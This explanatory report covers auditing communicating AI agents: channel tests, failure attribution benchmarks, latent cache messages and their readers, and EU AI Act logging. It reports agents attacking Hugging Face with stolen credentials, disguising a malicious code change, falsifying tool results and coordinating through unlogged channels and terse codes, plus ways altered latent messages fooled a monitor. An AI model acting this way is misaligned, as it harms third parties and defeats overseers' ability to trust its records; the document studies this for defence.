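A log of approved channels can't show what agents sent through other ones. To find out, a company has to test every place where an agent can write something that another agent or an outsider can read, including shared services, stored files and websites.

One way to find unrecorded channels is to plant a marker. A test program with the same permissions as an ordinary agent tries to write a random string everywhere it can. A second program, in an environment that is supposed to be isolated from the first, searches for the string. If it finds the string, there is a channel, and the company can close it or start recording it. OpenAI's package service would have failed this test in May. The company should repeat the test after every change to the system, because a repair can leave another route open, as the rebuilt service did in July.

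The company can also compare the traffic at the boundary with what the agents' work should produce. The part of the package service that held the main message board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a first inspection that fewer than 5% of the other 18.8 million came from ordinary use. An auditor could have seen from this that something was wrong without decoding any messages, however often the agents changed their format.

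The company should record every outgoing request from agents that can reach the internet, including requests on connections meant only for reading. It could also have the software add the company's name and a contact address to each request. The administrator of DseWiki could then have reported the problem in June, instead of deleting pages for days without knowing whom to ask.

No test can prove that there are no other channels, but two separate searches can help estimate how many remain. Suppose the company's security team finds eight channels and an outside team finds six, four of which the security team had also found. The security team found four of the outside team's six, which suggests that it finds about two thirds of all channels, so there are probably about 12 in total. Together the teams have found ten different channels, which leaves about two. This estimate assumes that the teams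 search independently and that all channels are equally easy to find. If some are hard for both teams to find, the true number will be higher.

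## Can the record show which agent caused an outcome?

Suppose the company in the email case has kept a perfect record. Every message has its envelope, nobody has altered the log, and the agents had no unrecorded channel. The auditor can see that agent B sent out the customer's payment history and that agent A had given it the task, but may still not know whose conduct made the difference. People tend to run these questions together when they ask who is to blame, although each needs its own evidence:

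| Question | Answer in the email case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who performed the act? | Agent B | The log entry for the email, with a signature |
| Who asked for it? | Agent A, for the operator | The delegation chain |
| Whose conduct made the difference? | Agent A if it asked for too much, the skill if it fetched too much, agent B if it should have left the data out, or all three | A comparison with what would have happened otherwise |

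A log records only what happened, so it can't show what would have happened if agent A had asked for less. The auditor has to infer that or test it. An agent may also have caused the outcome by doing nothing. If a checking agent was supposed to read the company's outgoing emails and never read this one, its inaction affected the outcome but left no entry in the log.

### Changing one message and running the task again

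The most direct test is counterfactual replay, which means changing one message, running the task again from that point and seeing whether the outcome changes. To test agent A's request, the company would do the following:

1. Restore both agents to the state they were in just before agent A sent the request.
2. Replace the request for the customer's full record with a request for a name and address.
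3. Let the agents carry on, with the email going to a test mailbox.
4. Check whether the email contains the payment history.

If the changed replay doesn't leak the payment history, the request seems to have caused the leak. But models' output varies randomly, so a second run might have left out the payment history even with the request unchanged. If 60% of unchanged replays leak the data, a single clean replay is weak evidence, because 40% of unchanged replays would be clean too. The company has to run both versions many times and compare the rates. If 12 of 20 unchanged replays leak the data and 2 of 20 changed ones do, the request raised the risk by 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 75. With 100 replays of each version and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 39 to 61.

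By the time of the audit, the outside service may also have fixed its software, and the model's provider may have withdrawn the version that agent B ran on. The company can play back the service's saved replies instead of calling it again, but only while the agents make the same requests as before. In this case they request just a name and address, which nobody had requested, so someone has to make up the reply, and the result depends partly on that guess.

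Du and Chen describe the conditions that make an exact replay possible. The model's weights, tool versions and random seeds must stay fixed, and replays must run one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Running several at once can change the output, because the server then adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't meet these conditions, so it has to settle for a statistical answer like the one above.

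### How often do automated methods name the right agent?

Replay takes a lot of computation, so many researchers instead have a language model read the log of a failed run and identify the agent that caused the failure. The standard benchmark for this is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It has 184 failed runs in which people have labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to Du and Chen, the best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

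Another 2025 paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues), suggests one reason for the low scores. Du and Chen cite its finding that many failures come from coordination between agents rather than from any single model. If two agents misunderstood each other, naming one of them as the cause is partly arbitrary. Failures are also common enough to matter. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Cemri, Pan and colleagues that a system called HyperAgent failed on 74.7% of a set of software repairs.

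Identifying the agent that caused an outcome is easier than identifying the step that caused it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may speak many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still pick the right agent. In a team of four, random guessing would pick the right agent a quarter of the time.

Missing information is part of the difficulty. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they were given. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. It includes each agent's full input, the system's settings and an environment for running the task again.

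| TraceElephant: what the method had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace without agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and re-execution | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace and re-execution, correct answer unknown | 60.6% | 27.6% |

Most of the improvement came from recording the agents' inputs, which OpenTelemetry's conventions omit by default. A company that keeps that default is therefore much less likely to find the decisive step. Re-execution helped much less. The bottom row is the most realistic for many audits, since a company investigating a failure often doesn't know what the right result would have been.

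Liao and colleagues (October 2026) report the best step accuracy so far on Who&When. Their method traces back from the step where the failure became visible through the steps whose information fed into it. It marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where it was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. A language model then compares up to four candidate steps and judges which one, if repaired, would have made the run succeed.

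This beat the previous best by 3.45 percentage points on runs from hand-built systems and by 4.40 on runs from automatically assembled ones. The hand-built group has only 58 runs, so 3.45 points is two runs. The method also relies on a model's estimate of what would have happened, without replaying any runs, and the benchmark's labels similarly rest on human opinion.

Researchers disagree on how to define the decisive step. Liao and colleagues follow Who&When in choosing the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues, in TraceElephant, make an exception: if a later agent was responsible for catching the error, they choose the step where that agent missed it. Suppose agent A asks for too much data, agent B copies it into an email, and a checking agent approves the email. From the same log, an auditor using Who&When's rule would blame agent A, while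 one using TraceElephant's rule would blame the checking agent.

People who apply the same rule also disagree. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step before they discussed the difficult cases. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) responds to this difficulty by also scoring the reasons a model gives and the action it proposes the agent should have taken. This is closer to what an auditor needs, because an auditor can check a stated reason against the log. Another language model assigns the scores, although three different judges ranked the tested models in much the same order.

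These percentages may rise with newer models. The runs in Who&When came from agents that used GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), and Chen and colleagues' tests used models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. But a method that names the wrong agent in one case out of three is only good for deciding where an engineer should look first, not which supplier should pay for the damage.

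### When several agents share the cause

Any method that has to name one culprit will fail if there are two. Suppose agent B puts the payment history in the body of the email and agent C attaches a file that also contains it. Removing either copy still leaves a disclosure, so a replay that changes one message at a time would suggest that neither agent caused it.

Audita, Du and Chen's system of signed messages that cite one another, includes a way to calculate shared responsibility. It works in four steps:

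1. The auditor defines the outcome as a condition that a program can check, such as "an email to an outsider contains payment data".
2. The software collects every verified message that citations connect to the outcome.
3. It drops the messages whose effect never came about. Each message in Audita states the effect its author intends, so if agent C's attachment failed to upload, agent C drops out here.
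4. It searches for the smallest sets of messages or omissions whose change would have prevented the outcome, and confirms each set by replay.

An agent's degree of responsibility is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where X is such a set that includes the agent's conduct, and W is a set of other events that the test has to hold as they actually were. If an agent belongs to several sets, its highest score counts. In the example, the software has to change both agents' messages to prevent the disclosure and doesn't have to hold anything else fixed. X then has two members and W has none, so agents B and C each get ½. In the original case, changing either agent A's request or agent B's copying might have been enough, and then both would get 1. The degrees therefore aren't shares of the blame and don't have to add up to one.

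Audita also separates causing harm from being at fault. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent's conduct contributed to the outcome and broke a duty that the company had registered in advance. Agent A could have a degree of 1 and still not be at fault if its instructions allowed it to request full records. If an agent broke a duty without affecting the outcome, Audita reports the breach but does not find the agent culpable for the harm.

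Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds an agent culpable if it kept its duties, even if other agents conspire against it. The proof relies on Audita's usual assumptions of no unrecorded channels and no stolen keys, and also requires that the company can replay the run exactly. They tested this guarantee in 600 simulated incidents in which a malicious agent arranged its own behaviour so that an innocent agent's message was necessary for the harm. The innocent agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable.

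Du and Chen also prove that, as long as agents can make honest mistakes, no standard of this kind can both clear every agent that kept its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. If agent B followed all its rules and still mistook a payment history for a delivery address, nobody is culpable. The company would have to pay for the damage without being able to point to a breach.

For the main experiment, Du and Chen used a team of language models that solved school maths problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers calculated answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The researchers introduced faults and compared each method's verdict with the true degrees of responsibility, adding up the differences over all the agents:

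| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model names the culprit | 0.589 |
| Change one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Average each agent's effect over all combinations of the others (Shapley values) | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with duties and the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, because the aggregator would have caught the solver's mistake if it had done its duty. A method that names only one agent can't get such a case fully right. But the "true" degrees of responsibility are based on the same theory that Audita uses, so the comparison favours Audita. The experiment shows that Audita calculates this kind of responsibility well, but not whether a court or an insurer would accept the definition.

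Blame also depends heavily on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. A company that registers strict duties for its suppliers' agents and loose ones for its own could therefore shift the blame without altering the log. The parties should agree on the duties before anything goes wrong.

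In 300 simulated robot accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita never named a culprit. Language models acting as judges named one in every run, even though their instructions offered "none" as an answer. An auditor who asks a language model which agent was to blame should therefore expect it to name one, even when no agent was at fault.

Audita's advantage depends on replaying cases. The cases in Who&When can't be re-run, and on them a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for a language model using the benchmark's own methods. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination to unrecorded channels, Audita missed some of the responsibility but never assigned too much to any agent.

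The number of candidate causes is a more serious limit. The calculation takes about a second with eight candidates, and each additional one doubles the time. At that rate, 20 candidates would take over an hour, and 30 would take about seven weeks.

### When only the text is left

Sometimes the auditor has no log, for example because someone pasted only the agents' joint answer into a report or because a partner refuses to hand over its traces. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which puts evidence of authorship into the text itself.

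A language model writes by choosing each token from a list of probabilities. In this method, every agent has a secret key that makes some choices slightly more likely and others slightly less. Readers shouldn't notice, but an auditor who holds a registry of the keys can test for the pattern. For each token j and agent a, the auditor calculates a score xⱼ(a) for how well the token fits the agent's key, and then averages the scores over a window of w tokens:

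f(t, a) = (1/w) × (xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a))

The average is positive under the key of the agent that wrote the passage and close to zero under any other key. The software marks a boundary between two authors where the best-fitting key changes.

Nian and colleagues tested this with teams of four, five and six agents in three arrangements: a chain, a star and a tree. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. Language models given only the text got less than 33% right. The marks didn't noticeably affect the agents' accuracy on two sets of 100 maths problems, though a small effect could be missed with sets of that size.

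Knowing who wrote each passage doesn't reliably show who caused a failure. Nian and colleagues removed all the agents' names from Who&When transcripts and had a small language model look for the responsible agent. Without the marks, it was right in at most 4.2% of cases. With names recovered from the marks, it was right in 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 33% to 54% when the marked transcripts kept their names. The marks make some attribution possible when names are missing, but the model is then only about as accurate as a random guess among four known agents.

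The method can't recover anything missing from the surviving text. If agent A's request isn't in the email, the marks can't show that agent A asked for the payment history. The marks give the order of the passages, which may differ from the order in which the agents worked. They don't cover tool calls. Rewriting the text also weakens the marks. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and Nian and colleagues didn't test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the marks.

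The method also works poorly for adaptive agents. It worked best with a window of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. If agents have shortened their messages to two-letter codes, there is too little text to carry a mark, and the model has hardly any choice of words for the method to influence. The method also requires everyone to cooperate in advance, because a partner's agent leaves no mark unless it has a registered key.

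### Reading a million entries in six days

These experiments involved small teams, but after the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues had to establish what roughly 1,200 agents had done. They had a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them pieces of files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

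Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 worth of model time that OpenAI provided free. These analysis agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to delete messages, and rated each example from 1 to 5. Other agents then followed up the most important examples and wrote reports.

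The investigators tried to identify who wrote each message by searching the transcripts for the action that posted it. They tested this method on 100 random messages that weren't files. An analysis agent found the exact action for 93, found only the probable author for about six, and couldn't identify an author for one. In some of the cases with only a probable author, the transcript had been cut short. In others, the agent's container (the closed environment it ran in) had been reset, which erased its recent activity.

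Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but recorded only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim about authorship, because with one failure in 100, the true share of messages with an identifiable author could be as low as about 95%.

The same test had earlier exposed a serious gap. In early August, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They traced a sample of messages and found that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI ran a larger check and put the coverage at roughly 30%. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators discovered that agents had falsified some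 tool results only when they had this larger set. An auditor should always run such a check, because it tests the completeness of one record against another and doesn't rely on the company's assurance.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only approximate ones for the start and end of each run. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the rest in the time available. The investigators searched for moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the clock at 10:00 and again 20 steps later at 10:10, they would place the fifth step at 10:02:30.

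They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger in stretches without any. The estimates are accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but not to decide whether an objection arrived in time when an agent had given the others 40 seconds to object. Logging the time of each action would have made the estimates unnecessary.

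The investigators had several reasons to distrust the analysis agents. One agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The searches missed some falsified tool results, including those of the agent that had started the board. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

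Wijk and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind the attack, so the investigators were asking a model to report on copies of itself. They found no specific case of lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed one. They couldn't check everything by hand because the analysis agents produced well over 1,000 pages of reports. For three of the 12 searches, they didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

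The investigators still judge that they could not have completed the investigation in the time they had without AI, and the arithmetic supports that judgment. A future auditor could reduce the risk by giving the same transcripts to a model from another company and comparing the results. It would also help to hide invented examples of misconduct in the transcripts. If the reading agents find 40 out of 50, they probably miss about a fifth of similar real cases. They may miss a larger share of subtle cases, which are harder to invent.

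With nearly all the messages traced, the investigators could show that one agent had suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials and that another found some the next day. But they couldn't test whether the attack would have happened without either agent, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model that most of the attackers ran on, and nobody could replay the run with one message removed. Removing the agent that started the main board might not have changed much, because other agents had already opened a different board.

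## Can messages that are not in words be audited?

Wijk and colleagues had far more transcripts than they could read, but the transcripts were in words, so a person could check any passage that mattered. Agents can also exchange messages that people can't read. How hard these messages are to audit depends mainly on whether anyone wrote down what they mean.

| What the agents send | Example | What an auditor needs to read it |
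|---|---|---|
| Structured data | "Precipitation: 12" | The document that defines the fields |
| Shorthand that the agents agreed on | "7K" for an accepted offer | The agents' definition, or the messages in which they settled it |
| A code that the agents learned in training | Symbol 41 | Many logged uses, because no definition exists |
| A latent message | 65 million numbers | The model that can process them, and a way to test what they convey |

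Structured data is the easiest to audit. It is also very common, since every agent-to-agent protocol that Sander and colleagues classified can combine it with free text. Shorthand is nearly as easy to audit if the company archives the agents' protocol documents.

### Codes that agents learn in training

Researchers studied learned codes before agents were built on language models. In a 2017 experiment, Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni had two neural networks play a guessing game. Both networks received the same two pictures, but only the sender's input showed which one was the target. The sender sent a symbol, and the receiver used it to guess the target. The symbols meant nothing at first, but training rewarded correct guesses, so the networks came to use them consistently. Researchers call this emergent communication.

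An auditor can try to build a dictionary for such a code by comparing each logged symbol with the situation in which an agent sent it. This works for common symbols. But if a code has 100 symbols and each message contains two, there are 10,000 possible messages, and many may appear in the log only once or never.

A dictionary also doesn't show that the receiver uses the symbols. If the weather agent sends symbol 41 on rainy days, the booking agent might ignore it and get its forecasts elsewhere. In 2019, Ryan Lowe and colleagues distinguished between a message carrying information and the receiver using it, and found that common measures could show the first even when the second was absent. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applies the same distinction to language models that exchange numbers.

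### How latent exchange works

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's list based on the tokens before it. The list at any point in the stack is called a hidden state, and the model uses the final one to choose the next token.

Each layer also computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and then draws on their values. It stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache works as a memory of everything the model has processed so far.

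LatentMAS, a system that Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) present in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, passes this memory from one agent to the next:

1. Agent A's model reads its instructions and the task, and fills its cache.
2. The model then reasons without writing. It feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, after multiplying it by a matrix that makes it resemble an ordinary input. Accuracy was best with about 40 to 80 such steps.
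3. The software copies the keys and values from every layer of agent A's model.
4. It places them in front of the keys and values in the same layers of agent B's model.
5. Agent B continues from there, much as if it had processed agent A's material itself. Only the last agent in the chain writes text.

The copied cache covers agent A's input as well as its reasoning. In the email case, agent A would therefore pass on everything it had read about the customer, even if agent B needed only a name and address.

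Agent B's model can use the cache only if its layers match those of the model that produced it and both models represent information in the same way. LatentMAS ensures this by running all agents on the same model. Models with different designs need a learned converter. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Cache-to-Cache* that the raw caches of two models of different sizes were far apart, but that a trained network could move one into the range of the other.

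The system has both models read the same question. A converter then combines the two caches and adds the result to the receiver's cache. The converter learns which layers benefit from this addition, and it also has to match up the two models' tokens and layers. For a receiver with about 600 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the converter had 478 million.

Fu and colleagues train a converter for each pair of models. Ten different models that all send to one another would need 90 converters, one for each direction. Without a converter, an agent can't send caches to a partner that runs an unfamiliar model, though it can write to that partner in English immediately. For now, this limits how far latent exchange can spread without somebody deciding to set it up.

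### What the agents gain

Both 2025 systems did better than the same models exchanging text:

| | Accuracy | Speed | Text written |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, four agents in a chain | 2.8% higher | 4 times faster | 70.8% fewer tokens |
| LatentMAS, three experts and a summarizer | 4.6% higher | 4.3 times faster | 83.7% fewer tokens |
| Cache-to-Cache | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher | 2.5 times faster on average | The sender writes nothing |

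These methods are faster because the sender doesn't have to write out a message. In one of Fu and colleagues' measurements, writing an 80-token message took 1.3 seconds, while converting the cache took 0.09 seconds. The gains in accuracy are less consistent. On individual tests, LatentMAS ranged from 1.6 points worse than text to 5.4 points better. LatentMAS was tested on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the receiver in Cache-to-Cache's main test had 600 million, so the results may not carry over to the larger models that companies use for difficult work.

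Researchers have since tried to remove some of the restrictions. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the caches of two models of different sizes without a trained converter. The receiver was more accurate and began its answer sooner than when the models communicated in text. But the caches must have the same dimensions, and the tests used only models from one family. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) trains a model to compress hidden states before sending them. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 such works and lists auditability among the things designers trade against capacity and cost.

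### Did the message make a difference?

An auditor can test whether a latent message affected the receiver's behaviour without being able to read it. The auditor replaces the message with one from a different task and keeps everything else the same, as in the counterfactual replay of a written message. If the receiver's behaviour doesn't change, the content of the original message probably wasn't responsible for it.

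Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, applied this test to LatentMAS. In one experiment, the sender saw randomly generated facts that the receiver needed to answer a question. With the right cache, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three rounds. With a cache that lacked the relevant facts, it answered 23% to 25% correctly, about the same as guessing. When the researchers swapped in the cache from another question, about 64% of the answers followed that question's facts.

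The result was very different on standard tests of maths, science and medicine, where the receiver could work out the answer alone. Swapping the caches changed accuracy by less than the 2.8-point gain that Zou and colleagues reported for the chain of agents. On one medical test, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping it lowered accuracy by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have needed some well-formed cache for that test, but not the one for the question it was answering.

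So better test scores don't show that agents are exchanging useful thoughts, though in some systems the cache can transmit private facts almost perfectly. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of private facts in the released version of Cache-to-Cache, because the receiver got about 23% right whether or not it had the correct cache.

A swap test can answer several questions. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies models that write by refining a whole draft, distinguishes the presence of a message, its content and the identity of its sender. Zhang and Emu also compare the sender's message with one the receiver generates for itself, to see whether a second agent contributed anything. Their comparisons used only 40 to 100 problems each, and many were inconclusive. An auditor testing a single disputed message would have to run the task many times.

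### What it costs to keep the numbers

The swap test requires a copy of the message, and latent messages are very large. Take a model with 32 layers, each with eight key-value heads (parts of a layer that store separate keys and values). If each key and each value has 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes, one token needs

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. A message of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 131 megabytes. The same message as English text takes about four kilobytes, or roughly 30,000 times less. If OpenAI's agents had sent their 70,000 messages and files as caches of this size, one week's log would have filled about nine terabytes instead of 280 megabytes.

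A company could instead store agent A's input and recompute the cache when an auditor asks for it. Cheng and colleagues describe the sender's part of LatentMAS as deterministic, since the model doesn't pick tokens at random while it reasons in numbers. The company would have to keep the exact model, and a model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, about as much as 120 stored messages. Rounding differences could still change the numbers slightly, so the new cache might not match a hash of the original. If agent A had itself received a latent message, the company would have to recompute the chain from the beginning.

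Storing the numbers preserves the message but doesn't make it readable. A hash can show that nobody has altered a cache, and *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studies the integrity of caches that agents send each other. But no list shows which number stands for, say, a customer's address. A fact may be spread over many numbers, and what each contributes depends on the others and on the model that processes them. An auditor can get a description in English by feeding the cache into the same model and asking what it contains, but the model may fill gaps with information from its training.

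### A text summary alongside

The simplest remedy is to have the sender write a summary for the log. LatentMAS has a debug mode that does roughly this. Each agent produces a latent message and a text response from the same context, but passes only the latent message to the next agent.

Zou and colleagues checked 100 such texts by hand. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the system's final answer was correct, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong. This suggests that reading the text is useful for finding mistakes, though 20 failures on school maths problems is a small sample.

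The check doesn't show that the text and the latent message have the same content, because the model doesn't derive the text from the latent message. The two are more like separate answers to the same question. A text could be entirely correct and still leave out the payment history that the cache contained.

A company can test for omissions by changing one fact in the sender's input, such as the customer's address. If the receiver's behaviour changes but the summary doesn't, the summary has left out something that mattered. As with other monitored text, the company shouldn't train the agents on the alarms that their summaries raise.

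Writing summaries also uses up much of the time that latent exchange saves. The next agent doesn't have to wait for the summary, but the company still pays for it. The company could summarize only a random sample of messages, if it can accept having no summary of most messages.

In some systems, such as the one in *HyLaT* (2026), agents send text and latent tokens together. *When Latent Agents Lie* says this approach is meant to keep more controllability than a fully latent exchange. However, *HyLaT* reports that in the second round of a conversation, the model's latent reasoning attended mostly to the other agent's latent tokens. *HyLaT* acknowledges that attention doesn't prove influence, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the important part of a message is in the text.

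### A trained reader

A company can train a separate model to read the latent message instead of relying on the sender's summary. The reader model in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) chooses between possible answers to a question about the cache rather than writing a free translation. This takes little computation, but someone has to decide in advance what to ask.

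They used it to check whether a sender's latent message agreed with its public statement. For each message, the software derives k factual questions whose answers follow from the public information and the statement. The reader looks at the cache m and estimates how likely each expected answer âᵢ is. The score is the average of the logarithms:

Γ = (1/k) × (log p(â₁ | m) + … + log p(âₖ | m))

A low score means that the cache seems to contradict the statement. The researchers set the alarm threshold using messages known to be genuine.

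On synthetic exchanges between two copies of a small model, with 16 questions per message, the reader answered 99.5% of the factual questions correctly. When the researchers replaced messages with versions in which one private fact was different, the reader detected 93.1% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 83.9% with a stricter threshold and a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A version of the reader with no access to the cache got only half of the yes-or-no questions right, which shows that the reader was using the message.

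As with other monitors, most alarms would be false if substitutions were rare. More basically, the reader works from a compressed copy of the cache that includes only four layers, so it can't detect changes to anything the compression removes. When Wang and colleagues altered messages to mislead the receiver and pass the check, about 70% succeeded in one set-up and over 95% in another. They conclude that a content check should supplement protected transport, not replace it. The reader therefore provides better evidence about accidental disagreements than about an agent or intruder trying to deceive the auditor.

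A company can test such a reader by planting known facts in the sender's input and counting how many the reader recovers. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes either agent's model. The reader may recover a fact that the receiver never used, so an auditor still needs the swap test to show that the fact caused a disclosure.

### Keeping latent exchange inside one company

A company can also allow latent exchange only among agents it runs, and treat them as one unit. The log then records in words what goes into and out of the group. If two of these agents leak a customer's data, the customer can hold the company responsible without knowing which agent made the mistake.

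The company's engineers do need to know, and the boundary doesn't help them. They can rerun the group with different inputs or swapped caches, because the company has the models and can keep the original inputs. An outside auditor of a mixed group might have neither the models nor the original inputs.

Caches sent without text can still expose private information. Wang and colleagues' reader recovered private values from caches with 99.3% accuracy, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiment the receiving model recovered them without special training. These later results leave little reason to rely on Fu and colleagues' suggestion that sending caches without text could improve privacy by limiting what is exposed. A company should treat a cache as though it contained the full text of everything the sender had read, which is a good reason not to send it to another firm.

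The company can test the boundary by checking whether a cache planted in one agent can reach an agent outside the group. Its gateway should also reject data in undeclared formats, since A2A messages can contain raw bytes. None of these studies tested such a boundary in a working company. The argument for it is based on the technical limits of latent exchange and on one operator controlling all the evidence.

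### Requiring text for outside messages and actions

The safest rule is to require text or structured data whenever a message goes to another organization or triggers an action, such as sending an email or making a payment. The organization's gateway should also remove any latent content from outgoing messages. The partner's agent then receives only what the log contains, so nobody has to test whether a summary matches the latent content.

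Removing latent content is harder for actions inside the company, because agent B may already have agent A's cache when it decides to send the email. But the company can use the swap test to check whether the written request is enough to explain the email. It reruns agent B's decision with the same request and a cache from an unrelated task. If agent B usually sends the same email, the request probably accounts for it. If it doesn't, the original cache contributed something the request leaves out.

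The rule reduces accuracy as well as speed. When Zou and colleagues made LatentMAS agents communicate in text, accuracy fell by eight to nine points on three tests. But they passed on only the last 128 tokens of each message, which may explain part of the drop. In Fu and colleagues' timing test, communicating in text took 1.15 seconds longer per question. That delay would add up over thousands of internal messages, but it hardly matters before a payment.

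Ordinary text can also carry meaning that a reader misses. For payments and disclosures of personal data, the company should therefore put the amount, recipient and data to be sent in structured fields, and the software that carries out the action should use only those fields.

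## Who must keep the records, and who may read them?

A company can usually decide what to log, how long to keep it and whom to show it to. The European Union's AI Act will take some of these decisions away from companies that supply or use certain AI systems. But its rules leave out much of what an auditor of communicating agents needs. Companies also have to obey privacy law, which often requires them to keep less.

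### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy, and Annex I covers AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The agents in the email case probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because writing to customers isn't listed in Annex III. Suppose a bank uses agent A to assess loan applications, and agent A gets information about the applicants from agent B, which a data firm runs.

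Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be built to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 covers log-keeping by the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 26(6) covers log-keeping by the deployer, the organization that uses the system under its authority.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months may be too short for a loan, because a customer can easily discover a year later that the bank had the wrong information about her.

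None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original date, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

### Is a message between agents an event?

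Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations that may lead to a risk or a "substantial modification" of the system, helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The Act doesn't define "event", and Article 12 doesn't mention messages between agents. If agent B tells agent A that an applicant has missed three payments, and agent A then rejects her, nobody could properly monitor the system without that message. So the most natural reading is that a message counts as an event if it can affect the result. A bank could argue for a narrower reading, such as one where logging the rejection is enough.

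Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. The log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A log could meet all four requirements and still omit everything the system's agents wrote to each other.

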